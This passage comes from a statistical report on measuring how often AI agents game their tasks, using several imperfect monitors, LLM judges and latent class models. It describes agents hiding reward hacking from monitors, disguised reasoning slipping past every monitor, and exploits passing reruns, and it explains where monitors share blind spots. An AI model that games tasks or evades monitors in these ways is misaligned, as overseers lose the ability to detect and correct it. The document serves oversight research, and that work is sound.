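| − − + | 193.9 | 243.9 | 197.5 |
| − − − | 7,581.1 | 7,631.1 | 7,757.5 |

An evaluator who fits the independence model to either of the last two columns gets these estimates:

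| | True value | With shared misses | With shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 7.9% | 14.6% |
| Sensitivity of A | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Specificity of A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Sensitivity of B | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Specificity of B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Sensitivity of C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Specificity of C | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Both sets of estimates reproduce all eight counts exactly, so the evaluator cannot detect the bias from the counts. A sensitivity of exactly 1.00 might raise suspicion, but if the covariance were half as large, the model would estimate a prevalence of 8.8% and sensitivities of 0.90 for A and 0.67 for B, which look ordinary.

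Splitting the 1,000 gamed runs into two groups shows why the model underestimates gaming. In the first group of 789 runs, A flags every run and B flags 73%. In the other 211, A flags 5% and B flags 10%, the same rates as on clean runs. This split gives the right number of joint flags, so the verdicts of A and B are the same as if those 211 runs had been clean, and the model puts them in the clean class. C correctly flags about half of them, but the model counts those flags as false alarms.

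Shared false alarms have the opposite effect and raise the estimated rate of gaming. A and B's verdicts are the same as if about 456 of the 9,000 clean runs had been gamed, so the model adds those runs to the gamed class. C rarely flags these runs, which A and B often flag wrongly, so the model treats C's correct verdicts as misses and C's estimated sensitivity falls from 0.50 to 0.35. An evaluator who used these estimates to decide which monitor to drop could easily drop C.

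### How the covariances enter the estimate

The formula for the prevalence used the covariances of the three pairs of monitors and the third moment T. Shared errors between A and B change two of these four quantities:

cAB = v·JA·JB + πκ₁ + (1 − π)κ₀

T = v(1 − 2π)·JA·JB·JC + v·JC(κ₁ − κ₀)

Errors shared by A and B add the average of their within-class covariances to their covariance across all runs. They also add a term to T that depends on the difference between κ₁ and κ₀, because C flags gamed runs more often than clean ones. Extra agreement between A and B on gamed runs therefore produces more triple flags than expected from the pairwise covariances, and extra agreement on clean runs produces fewer.

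With shared misses, cAB rises from 0.03375 to 0.04375 and T from 0.01296 to 0.01728. The ratio T²/(cAB·cAC·cBC) increases from 7.11 to 9.75, so the estimate of v is 1/13.75 = 0.0727 and the estimated prevalence is 7.9%. With shared false alarms instead, cAB rises to 0.05175 and T falls to 0.01210. The ratio drops to 4.04, so the estimate of v is 0.124 and the estimated prevalence is 14.6%.

If the monitors share only misses, the model leaves out a fraction h = κ₁/(κ₁ + JA·JB) of the gaming and estimates a prevalence of π(1 − h) instead of π. If they share only false alarms, the model counts a fraction t = κ₀/(κ₀ + JA·JB) of clean runs as gamed and estimates π + (1 − π)t. These formulas hold as long as the implied error rates stay between 0 and 1. In the example, h is 21% and t is 5.1%.

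Neither fraction depends on the prevalence, so shared false alarms bias the estimate more than shared misses when gaming is rare. If agents gamed only 1% of runs, the same shared misses would lower the estimate to 0.8%, while the same shared false alarms would raise it to 6.0%. A given covariance also biases the estimate more when the monitors are weak, because JA·JB is then smaller.

The two biases can partly cancel. If A and B have both kinds of shared error, with the same covariances as before, the estimated prevalence is 11.0%, close to the true 10%. But A's estimated sensitivity is 0.99 and its estimated specificity is 0.98, when the true values are 0.80 and 0.95, and C's estimated sensitivity is 0.37. The estimates of the monitors' accuracy can therefore be badly wrong even when the prevalence estimate is about right.

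Replacing monitor C with a second group of runs does not remove the bias. Vacek studied how dependence affects this two-group Hui-Walter design in a 1985 paper, *The effect of conditional dependence on the evaluation of diagnostic tests*. In the earlier two-group example, agents gamed 10% and 40% of runs. If A and B have the shared misses described above in both groups, the estimates become 7.9% and 31.6%, and A again appears to catch every gamed run. If they have the shared false alarms instead, the estimates become 14.6% and 43.0%. The model fits the data exactly in both cases, even though the estimates are wrong. Some models include the covariances, but according to *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, results also depend on the form of dependence the analyst assumes.

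### When a latent class model makes monitors look too accurate

In the example, the model never underestimated the accuracy of A or B. Building on a 1988 result by Uebersax, Spencer gives two conditions under which a latent class model never underestimates a monitor's accuracy. One is that the monitor's fitted false-alarm and miss rates sum to at most 1, so that its fitted J is not negative. The other is that, within each latent class, the monitor is equally likely to flag a run whether or not the agent gamed the task.

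Each truly clean run belongs to either the model's clean class or its gamed class. The monitor flags those in the clean class at its fitted false-alarm rate and those in the gamed class at its fitted sensitivity, which is at least as high because J is not negative. The true false-alarm rate is an average of these two rates, so it can't be lower than the fitted one. The same argument applies to misses.

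In the invented cases, A and B satisfy both conditions, but C fails the second. Because A and B miss some of the same gaming, the model's clean class contains both honest runs and hidden gaming. C flags 2% of the honest runs and 50% of the hidden gaming, so its verdict still depends on a run's true status, and the model estimates its false-alarm rate at 3.1% instead of 2%. Spencer's result therefore rules out underrating A and B, but not C.

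Shared errors can make the estimated prevalence too high or too low, and both have happened in studies where the estimate could be checked. For the three hearing tests, the model's estimate was too high. The tests' false-alarm rates against the gold standard were 36% to 54%, but the model estimated 13% to 31%. The published figures imply that about 77 unimpaired people tested positive on all three tests, when independent errors would have produced about 30, and that about 37 impaired people tested negative on all three, instead of about 9.

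Spencer also describes a survey by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau in which the bias ran the other way. They asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three versions of a question about low or failing grades, then compared the answers with university records. The three versions missed 26%, 59% and 25% of the graduates who had received a D or an F. A latent class model estimated these rates from the answers alone as 2%, 45% and 1%. The error rates and the share who answered yes imply that about 60% of these graduates had such a grade according to the records, but only about 45% according to the model. Many graduates had evidently forgotten or concealed a bad grade consistently, and the model counted them as never having had one. An agent that consistently conceals its gaming would cause the same kind of underestimate.

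### How often LLM judges make the same mistakes

Two studies from 2026 measured shared errors among LLM judges on tasks with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when less than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

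Kohli summarises the loss of information with a formula from survey sampling. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error varies as much as that of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. For this panel of nine, that number is 2.2. The nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Some of these pairs were ambiguous, and the answer most people gave may not always be correct. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

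The study also tested the Dawid-Skene method, the basic latent class model for several raters. On the main data set, it gave the correct answer for 70.7% of pairs, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. It was 0.1 points worse than the vote on a second data set, 0.8 points better on a third and tied with it on a fourth. Kohli suggests that the method can misestimate error rates when judges' errors are highly correlated, as it did for A, B and C. These gaps are small, though, and Kohli scored the labels given to individual items, not an estimate of prevalence.

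Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better. The errors of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21. On 400 pairs, three frontier models (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent.

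Some of this correlation could come from mistakes in the reference answers, since accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong answer. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the reference answers at random, and the correlation among the ten small judges barely changed. The effect is larger for more accurate judges. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, judges that each erred independently 5% of the time would appear to have an error correlation of about 0.33. The true correlation among the frontier judges may therefore be lower than 0.56, but wrong reference answers would have to be fairly common to explain all of it.

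Neither study used gaming tasks, so evaluators can't simply insert these correlations into a model of agent runs. A judge looking for gaming may read a log thousands of lines long, and most of the runs it sees may be clean. An overall error correlation also doesn't separate shared misses from shared false alarms, and it can be positive even when errors are independent within each class, because monitors may all find one class harder than the other. For A and B, the overall correlation is 0.05 with unrelated errors, 0.17 with the shared misses and 0.27 with the shared false alarms. Both Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured stronger correlations than these among capable judges. Unless judges of gaming are much more independent than judges of text, evaluators should expect biases at least as large as those in the example.

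### Whether diverse monitors solve the problem

Picking monitors from different companies, the easiest way to make them less alike, seems to do little to reduce the errors they share. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.40 among Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between frontier models from different providers.

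A company's name may also be a poor guide to a model's origins. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though no public information links the two. The study also found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, which makes it harder to assemble a panel of judges that are both accurate and independent.

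New prompts did not help much either. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and changed the sampling temperature, but the average correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

Combining strong and weak models worked better. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges and small open judges had a correlation of only 0.07, and 0.17 on a second data set about safety. But the small judges were right on only 66% of pairs, and a weak monitor adds little information to a latent class model.

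Using different kinds of evidence is more promising because it removes some causes of shared errors. A held-out test doesn't use the agent's log, so gaps or innocent-sounding explanations in the log can't affect its result.

The benefit doesn't always require a new data source. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, asked a language model to check wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The model accepted 71.9% of them when the prompt told it to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, even though the proposed answer was still visible. This method works for problems the judge can solve, which may not include the tasks where evaluators most want to detect gaming.

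Monitors that see different evidence can still share some causes of error. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, compared reviews of submitted work, reviews of full logs and independent reruns. Some methods that resembled ordinary research choices passed review of the submitted work and remained unresolved after review of the full logs. Some exploits also passed the rerun. The reference labels came partly from language models, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't count gaming missed by both the labelling panel and the review panel, which can make the measured miss rate too low.

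Including one monitor whose errors are unrelated to the others' is not enough to remove the bias. In the running example, the estimates were wrong even though C's errors were unrelated to those of A and B. With three monitors, the independence model is valid only if no two of them share errors. An evaluator with two similar LLM judges and one held-out test therefore cannot rely on the test to correct for the errors the judges share. Replacing one of the judges with a monitor that uses a third kind of evidence would help more than adding another judge.

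### Agents that hide their gaming

Training can also cause monitors to miss the same gaming. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared real monitors with simulated ones whose errors were random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed gaming during training as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. A model can learn the pattern in a real monitor's misses, but random errors have no pattern to learn. After training against a real monitor, the remaining gaming is likely to be concentrated where that monitor is weakest.

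Monitors that played no part in the training may still share the weaknesses of the one that did. Zhou trained a small model against its own verdicts on mathematics answers. Its verdicts became more favourable while its accuracy stayed near 20%, and judges from other model families also accepted more of its wrong answers. A Llama model accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and a Gemma model accepted 92%, up from 76%. After training, 581 wrong answers got past all three judges. If the judges had made independent errors at the same individual rates, about 497 would have. The panel's failure therefore came mostly from each judge accepting more wrong answers, and less from the judges accepting the same ones.

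Disguised reasoning can have a similar effect on monitors that look for gaming. In *A False Average* (2026), most of the gamed runs whose reasoning had been rewritten to look innocent got past all four monitors, each of which had a different prompt.

Suppose that a new version of the agent in the running example still games 10% of runs but hides half of that gaming from A and B. The model then counts the hidden runs as clean and C's correct flags on them as false alarms. The estimated prevalence falls to 5%, and C's estimated false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 4.5%. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that the new version games half as often and that the log rule needs repair.

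If the agent can also hide its gaming from C, the verdicts contain no trace of it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a similar limit for judges that give numerical scores. If we raise our estimate of a response's true quality and lower our estimate of every judge's error by the same amount, the scores don't change, so we can't detect an error common to all the judges from the scores alone. They conclude that evaluators need outside evidence or further assumptions. For outside evidence, they recommend two checks that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, rather than two closely related language models.

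## Models and bounds that allow for shared errors

An evaluator who suspects that monitors share errors can add terms for those errors to the latent class model. Each term adds an unknown, and the independence model already has as many unknowns as three monitors supply free probabilities. The evaluator then needs more monitors or outside information, or has to report a range of prevalences instead of one estimate.

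### Covariance terms for named pairs

The most direct addition is the two covariances themselves, κ₁ among gamed runs and κ₀ among clean ones. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, use this model for two medical tests. For monitors A and B on gamed runs, it gives

P(both flag) = SeA·SeB + κ₁

P(only A flags) = SeA(1 − SeB) − κ₁

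P(only B flags) = (1 − SeA)SeB − κ₁

P(neither flags) = (1 − SeA)(1 − SeB) + κ₁

Clean runs follow the same pattern, with the false-alarm rates and κ₀. A positive covariance moves probability from disagreement to agreement. It has an upper limit, because the two monitors can't jointly flag more gamed runs than the less sensitive one flags alone. Dendukuri and Joseph consider only positive covariances, which gives

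0 ≤ κ₁ ≤ min(SeA, SeB) − SeA·SeB

0 ≤ κ₀ ≤ min(SpA, SpB) − SpA·SpB

For A and B, the upper limits are 0.12 and 0.045. In the running example, κ₁ was 0.10, close to its limit of 0.12, so the shared misses were nearly as strong as possible.

The model assumes that the evaluator knows which pairs of monitors share errors and that no other pairs do. With monitors A, B and C and covariances between A and B, it has nine unknowns but only seven free probabilities, so the data cannot determine all the unknowns. Each row of the table below fits the data with shared misses using a different κ₁ and κ₀ set to zero, and every row reproduces all eight counts exactly.

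| Assumed κ₁ | Prevalence | Se of A | Se of B | Sp of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.969 |
| 0.05 | 8.7% | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.973 |
| 0.10 (true value) | 10.0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.980 |
| 0.14 | 12.5% | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.994 |

The series ends at 13.6%, where C would never flag a clean run. If A and B may share false alarms too, the same counts fit any prevalence from 3.8% to 13.6%. Once A and B can share errors freely, C's two error rates determine the prevalence through the Rogan-Gladen formula, (μC − fC)/(SeC − fC), and the verdicts of A and B only limit what those rates can be.

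A fourth monitor, D, removes the ambiguity if neither C nor D shares errors with any other monitor. The evaluator can then treat the joint verdict of A and B as that of a single monitor with four possible outcomes. That leaves three independent sources of evidence, which is enough under Kruskal's theorem however the errors of A and B are related. A, C and D would identify the prevalence without B, but including B makes the estimate more precise and lets the evaluator estimate B's error rates and both covariances.

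Dendukuri and Joseph had only two tests when they reanalysed a survey of 162 Cambodian refugees for infection with *Strongyloides*, the parasitic worm in the sample-size study described earlier. Microscopy of stool samples was positive for 40 people, an antibody test was positive for 125, and both were positive for 38. These results give three free probabilities for seven unknowns, so the analysis relied on experts' prior estimates of the four error rates. With independent errors, the median estimate of prevalence was 76%, with a 95% interval of 52% to 91%. Letting the covariances take any value within the limits raised the median to 85% and changed the interval to 54% to 99%. Fixing the covariances at their maximum raised the median to 91%.

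The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, but it covers nearly half the scale. Dendukuri and Joseph warn that the priors still influence such estimates in an infinite sample, and suggest using the model as a sensitivity analysis when nothing is known about the dependence.

### A random effect for how hard a run is to judge

Covariance terms describe shared errors without explaining them. Qu, Tan and Kutner proposed a model in 1996 that gives them a cause. Each run has an unobserved score z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the probability that monitor j flags the run is

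P(flag | status d, z) = Φ(a_jd + b_jd·z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and d is 1 for gamed runs and 0 for clean ones. Among gamed runs, z measures how visible the gaming is; among clean runs, it measures how suspicious the honest work looks. The verdicts are independent once we know both the status and z, but all monitors react to the same z, so their errors tend to fall on the same runs. A monitor's overall sensitivity is its average over all values of z, which works out to Φ(a_j1/√(1 + b_j1²)).

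The parameter b has to be about 2.05 for both monitors to give A and B the shared misses of the running example. On a gamed run of average visibility, A has a 97% chance of raising a flag and B has a 72% chance. On a gamed run one standard deviation less visible, the chances fall to 45% and 7%. A covariance of 0.10 therefore implies that many gamed runs are almost certain to get past B.

The model has four unknowns per monitor plus the prevalence. Analysts often use one value of b for all monitors within a class, which reduces the total to 2k + 3 for k monitors. Dendukuri and Joseph used this simpler version on the refugee data and got a median prevalence of 82%, so the two forms of dependence gave similar estimates there.

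A single random effect fits best when one property of the run drives all the errors, such as how much evidence the agent left behind. It can't describe errors with two separate causes. Suppose an evaluator runs two judges that read the same log and two held-out tests that share the same gaps. The judges' errors are correlated with each other, and so are the tests', but the two pairs' errors are unrelated. One z shared by all four monitors would also correlate the judges' errors with the tests'. Adding a second random effect solves this but makes the model harder to fit.

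### Log-linear and Ising models

Covariance terms and random effects both have practical drawbacks. The limits on covariances become complicated with more than two monitors, and random-effect models are slow to fit. Log-linear models avoid both problems by adding the dependence on a logarithmic scale. Within each class, the probability of a pattern of verdicts y is proportional to

exp( Σⱼ λⱼyⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₗ λⱼₗyⱼyₗ )

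Dividing these values by their sum over all patterns turns them into valid probabilities, whatever the λ's are. λⱼₗ is the logarithm of an odds ratio. Among gamed runs with shared misses, the odds that B flags a run are about 24 times as high when A flags it as when A does not, so λAB is about 3.2. With unrelated errors, the odds ratio is 1 and λAB is 0. A monitor's sensitivity no longer corresponds to a single λ, so the analyst has to calculate it by adding up the probabilities of all patterns in which that monitor raises a flag.

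Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested this approach on data simulated from random-effect, covariance and log-linear models, with settings based on published medical studies. They fitted log-linear models that included the pairs of tests that were truly dependent. These models generally had much less bias than the independence model, but often needed large samples. One setting imitated five tests for childhood tuberculosis. With 2,000 simulated children, the log-linear model overestimated the sensitivity of one test by about 7 percentage points, even though the same model had generated the data. With 5,000 children, this bias shrank substantially, while the independence model's bias barely changed.

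Between 23% and 29% of the simulated children were infected, so 2,000 children included roughly 500 infected ones. If agents gamed 10% of runs, an evaluator would need about 5,000 runs to get 500 gamed ones.

An evaluator may not know which monitors share errors. Okkaoglu and colleagues also fitted models that included an interaction for every pair of tests, with priors that pull small interactions towards zero. When only infected people had correlated results, the estimates were about as good as with the correct pairs. But the method was less reliable at identifying the dependent pairs. With 2,000 people, it detected 46% to 56% of the real dependencies in two of the settings and 13% to 15% in the most complex one, where four of the five tests shared errors in both classes. In that setting, many of the fits to samples of 5,000 did not converge. An evaluator who uses the data to choose the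 pairs could easily miss an important dependency.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) applies the log-linear formula above to panels of LLM judges. An Ising model has a term for each judge and a "coupling" for each pair of judges. The paper compares a version with separate couplings in each class to one in which both classes share couplings.

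Whether the two classes share couplings affects how verdicts translate into a probability of gaming. With shared couplings, the interaction terms cancel when we compare the classes, so the best classification rule is a weighted vote whose weights account for redundant judges. With separate couplings, agreement between judges is also evidence. If two judges often agree on gamed runs but not on clean ones, a flag from both counts for more than the sum of their separate flags.

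Balasubramanian and colleagues tested both versions on six judges, fitting the models without labels. The table shows the share of items each method labelled correctly.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, independence | Ising, shared couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
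| Correctness of a summary | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains are larger than any Kohli found for the Dawid-Skene model over a majority vote, which suggests modelling dependence can be worth the effort. However, the experiments measured the accuracy of individual labels, not of the estimated prevalence or error rates. They also used 1,000 to 3,000 items per task, and the version with separate couplings has 43 unknowns for six judges.

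The next table compares the number of unknowns in each model with the number of free probabilities.

| Model | 3 monitors | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Covariances for one pair | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Random effect, one b per class | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Random effect, separate b for each monitor | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 |
| All pairs, shared couplings | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 |
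| All pairs, separate couplings | 13 | 21 | 31 | 43 |
| **Free probabilities** | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |

With three monitors, no model that allows for shared errors passes the counting test. Passing the test does not guarantee a unique solution, as Goodman's example showed for three classes.

### Asking one judge several times

Evaluators sometimes query the same judge repeatedly because that is easier than building a second monitor. Zhang and Martinez measured how much this helps in an experiment that collected ten verdicts per answer, 52,500 in all. In their experiment, a false alarm means accepting a wrong answer.

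A judge's repeated verdicts on the same answer were highly correlated. On the data set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation ρ between two such verdicts, measured among answers of the same class, was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten queries were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones by the formula that Kohli used for panels. Even for the judge with the least correlated verdicts in the main prompt condition, 20 queries would be worth 1.89 independent ones, and no number of queries would be worth more than 1.99.

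The standard latent class model for repeated verdicts treats the number of flags on each item as binomial, which assumes that ρ is zero. Zhang and Martinez fitted it to all 42 combinations in their experiment. In every case, the model's 95% interval for the false-alarm rate excluded the value computed from human labels, and the model underestimated the sum of the two error rates. The median underestimate was 0.31.

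In the running example, suppose that monitor A gives the same verdict each time it reads a run. Ten readings then produce ten flags on 12.5% of runs and none on the rest. A binomial model fits this pattern perfectly with a prevalence of 12.5% and error rates of zero for the monitor. Its prevalence estimate is therefore the raw flag rate, even though the repeated readings only show that the monitor is consistent, not that it is accurate.

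Zhang and Martinez replace the binomial with a *beta-binomial* distribution. Each run has its own probability p of a flag, and the judge's N verdicts are independent given p. Among gamed runs, p varies around the sensitivity; among clean runs, it varies around the false-alarm rate f. The probability of k flags is

P(k) = π·BB(k; N, Se, ρ) + (1 − π)·BB(k; N, f, ρ)

where BB(k; N, m, ρ) is the binomial probability of k flags averaged over a beta distribution for p, with parameters m(1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − m)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The correlation ρ is the only extra unknown, and the model assumes that it is the same in both classes.

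This extra unknown raises the number of queries needed from three to five. Because the queries are interchangeable, N of them supply only the frequencies of 0 to N flags, which are N free probabilities. Four queries therefore supply as many free probabilities as the beta-binomial model has unknowns, but the equations can still have two valid solutions. Zhang and Martinez give an example in which two sets of values produce exactly the same frequencies with four queries: a prevalence of 50% with Se = 0.90, Sp = 0.85 and ρ = 0.50, and a prevalence of 25% with Se = 0.95, Sp = 0.62 and ρ = 0.71. A fifth query distinguishes the two, and they prove that five are enough for almost all parameter values.

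On the balanced data set, the beta-binomial model's 95% intervals for the prevalence and the false-alarm rate each contained the human-label value about 90% of the time. But the intervals for the false-alarm rate were on average 53 percentage points wide, compared with 4 for the binomial model, so after allowing for shared errors, the ten verdicts provided little information about that rate.

On the harder data set, the model's intervals for the false-alarm rate covered the human-label value in only 57% of cases, mainly because of the seven combinations without a positive J. Among all 35 combinations with a positive J, the intervals missed that value four times, always for the smallest judge, whose J in those cases was between 0.07 and 0.16.

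High correlation caused the other failure. In simulations with a true prevalence of 30% and ten queries, the estimate was 1.6 percentage points too low when ρ was 0.50. When ρ was 0.90, it was 8.2 points too high, which is no better than asking the judge once. The 95% intervals then contained the true prevalence in 44% of simulations. Several of the real judges had correlations in this range.

These results come from a single type of task with short answers, so correlations for judges of agent runs may differ. Still, five readings by one judge can't replace three monitors with different evidence. An evaluator who has other monitors as well as one judge's repeated verdicts can combine those verdicts by a rule fixed in advance, such as a majority of five, and enter the result as a single monitor.

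### Different models, same fit

Albert and Dodd warned in 2004 that the choice of dependence model can change the estimates without changing how well the model fits the data. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021), a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, summarises this work. One of the models was the random effect described above. The other, a *finite mixture*, assumes that there are some people whom every test classifies correctly. For monitors, this means that a share η₁ of gamed runs is so blatant that every monitor flags them, and monitor j catches each of the others with probability wⱼ. Monitor j's sensitivity is then η₁ + (1 − η₁)wⱼ. Likewise, no monitor flags a certain share of clean runs.

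Both models let monitors agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. The models gave substantially different estimates of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, but it was usually very hard to tell statistically which model was right with ten or fewer tests, and few evaluations of gaming will have more than ten monitors.

An invented case shows where the ambiguity comes from. Suppose that each monitor flags 90% of the runs in one group, 40% in a second and 3% in a third, and that these groups make up 5%, 10% and 85% of all runs. The second group could consist of well-hidden gaming or of honest work that looks suspicious:

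| The second group is | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden gaming | 15% | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| suspicious honest work | 5% | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Both descriptions predict the same frequency for every pattern of verdicts. More monitors of this kind would make it clearer that there are three groups, but not whether runs in the second group are gaming. A dependence model can settle that only through its assumptions about how errors are distributed in each class. A monitor that used different evidence might separate the two kinds of run, if its own error rates were known.

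Labels are a more direct remedy. If a reviewer reads some of the runs that about 40% of monitors flagged and finds that nearly all are honest, the reviewer can reject the first description. Albert and Dodd later proposed collecting trusted labels for a subset of cases and fitting the model to the labelled and unlabelled cases together. Koukounari and colleagues concluded from simulations that such labels are necessary when prevalence is low, as it usually is for gaming.

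### Bounding the dependence

Without labels, an evaluator can still limit how strong the shared errors might be and report every prevalence within that limit. Ameur and colleagues call the limit a *dependence envelope*. For three judges, they start from the three pairwise covariances and the third moment T, the four quantities that gave the prevalence under independence. The evaluator chooses a bound Γ on how far each may be from the value that independence implies. A prevalence π stays in the reported set if some feasible values of the J's satisfy

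|cAB − vJAJB| ≤ Γ, |cAC − vJAJC| ≤ Γ, |cBC − vJBJC| ≤ Γ, |T − v(1 − 2π)JAJBJC| ≤ Γ

where v is π(1 − π), as before. If Γ is zero, only the independence estimate remains. Γ can also differ between the four quantities, so that an evaluator can allow for errors shared by two judges and trust a third.

In a simulated example in which a hidden factor affected all three judges, the agent's true success rate was 0.525 and the independence estimate was 0.502. With Γ matched to the dependence in the simulation, the set ran from 0.413 to 0.597. With half that Γ, it ran from 0.457 to 0.547, which still included the true rate. The matched set is 18 percentage points wide, although the independence estimate was off by only 2, because the set must cover every kind of dependence of a given size, including kinds that would have pushed the estimate further or in the other direction.

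In the running example with shared misses, cAB differs from its independence value by 0.010 and T differs from its own by 0.0043. An evaluator who allowed deviations of this size and trusted the covariances with C would report a prevalence between 6.2% and 13.7%, which includes the true value.

The evaluator can't estimate Γ from the same verdicts. With three monitors, the independence model usually reproduces the data exactly, so the unexplained part of each covariance is zero however many errors the monitors share. Ameur and colleagues accept three outside sources for Γ: human labels for some runs, tests in which the evaluator alters runs in known ways, and a range registered before the analysis. A registered range is still unreliable if the reasons for choosing it are weak. If none of these sources is available, they recommend reporting the independence estimate with a curve that shows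 how the result changes with Γ, and they advise against ranking agents.

### Bounds without any model of dependence

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* makes no assumption about how the monitors' errors are related. A panel's flags alone are then consistent with any prevalence from 0% to 100%, because the monitors might flag gamed and clean runs in the same patterns. Assuming that gamed runs attract at least as many flags as clean ones does not narrow this range, because both could still attract equally many.

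Minimum values for the error rates do narrow it. Suppose that labelled data show a monitor's sensitivity to be at least a and its specificity at least b. The flag rate μ can't be less than aπ, the share of all runs that are gamed and flagged. Nor can it exceed π + (1 − π)(1 − b), which assumes that the monitor catches all gaming and has the highest permitted false-alarm rate. Solving for the prevalence gives

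(μ + b − 1)/b ≤ π ≤ μ/a

Each monitor gives such a range, and the prevalence has to lie in all of them. In the running example, suppose that the evaluator has established these minimum values:

| Monitor | Flag rate | Minimum Se | Minimum Sp | Range for the prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5% | 0.75 | 0.93 | 5.9% to 16.7% |
| B | 15.0% | 0.55 | 0.88 | 3.4% to 27.3% |
| C | 6.8% | 0.45 | 0.97 | 3.9% to 15.1% |

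The prevalence is therefore between 5.9% and 15.1%. These bounds are the same whether the monitors' errors are unrelated, A and B share misses, or A and B share false alarms, because shared errors don't change the flag rates. The independence model gave 10.0%, 7.9% and 14.6% in those three cases.

The method is less useful when gaming is rare. If agents gamed 1% of runs, the same minimum values would give a range of 0% to 5.5%, because false alarms alone could explain all the flags. It may then help to calibrate a pattern of verdicts instead of a monitor. If labels show that at least 90% of the runs that all three monitors flag are gamed, the prevalence is at least 0.9 times the share of runs that all three flag.

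*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* applies the bounds to 1,000 texts judged by three language models. Experts had classified 65% of the texts as toxic. With error rates estimated from the experts' labels, the bounds put the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. Replacing those estimates with cautious lower limits, to allow for sampling error in the labels, widened the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%. GPT-4, the most accurate of the three models, determined both ends of the range, and the other two didn't narrow it.

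Adding monitors therefore helps less here than in a latent class model, where their agreement provides information. The bounds need only one good monitor with well-established error rates, but the minimum values must hold for the runs under study. A judge validated on short, obvious cases may fall below them on long ones.

### Choosing between independence, a dependence model and a range

The choice should depend on how the monitors work, and the evaluator should make it before seeing the verdicts.

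Independence is a reasonable main assumption if there are at least three informative monitors, no two of them use the same evidence, and no known property of the runs would make several of them fail together. The monitors might be a held-out test, a log rule and a judge that reads only the submitted code. The last condition is the hardest to meet, since subtle gaming can escape all three monitors. The evaluator should therefore also report how the estimate changes if one pair of monitors shares errors, as in the table of assumed values for κ₁.

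A dependence model is appropriate if the evaluator can name the pairs of monitors that share errors and has at least two other monitors that share errors neither with those pairs nor with each other. If monitors share errors because some runs are generally harder to judge than others, a random effect is more suitable than modeling separate pairs, and five or more monitors are advisable. The data should include several hundred gamed runs. The evaluator should also fit a second, equally plausible form of dependence and report both prevalence estimates if they differ by more than is acceptable for the decision.

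In all other cases, the evaluator should report a range. If labelled runs can establish minimum error rates, bounds that use no dependence model require the fewest assumptions. If outside evidence instead limits how strongly errors are related, a dependence envelope is the better choice. The two original BAITBENCH judges belong in this category, and adding a third language model that sees the same evidence would not change that.

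## Choosing priors

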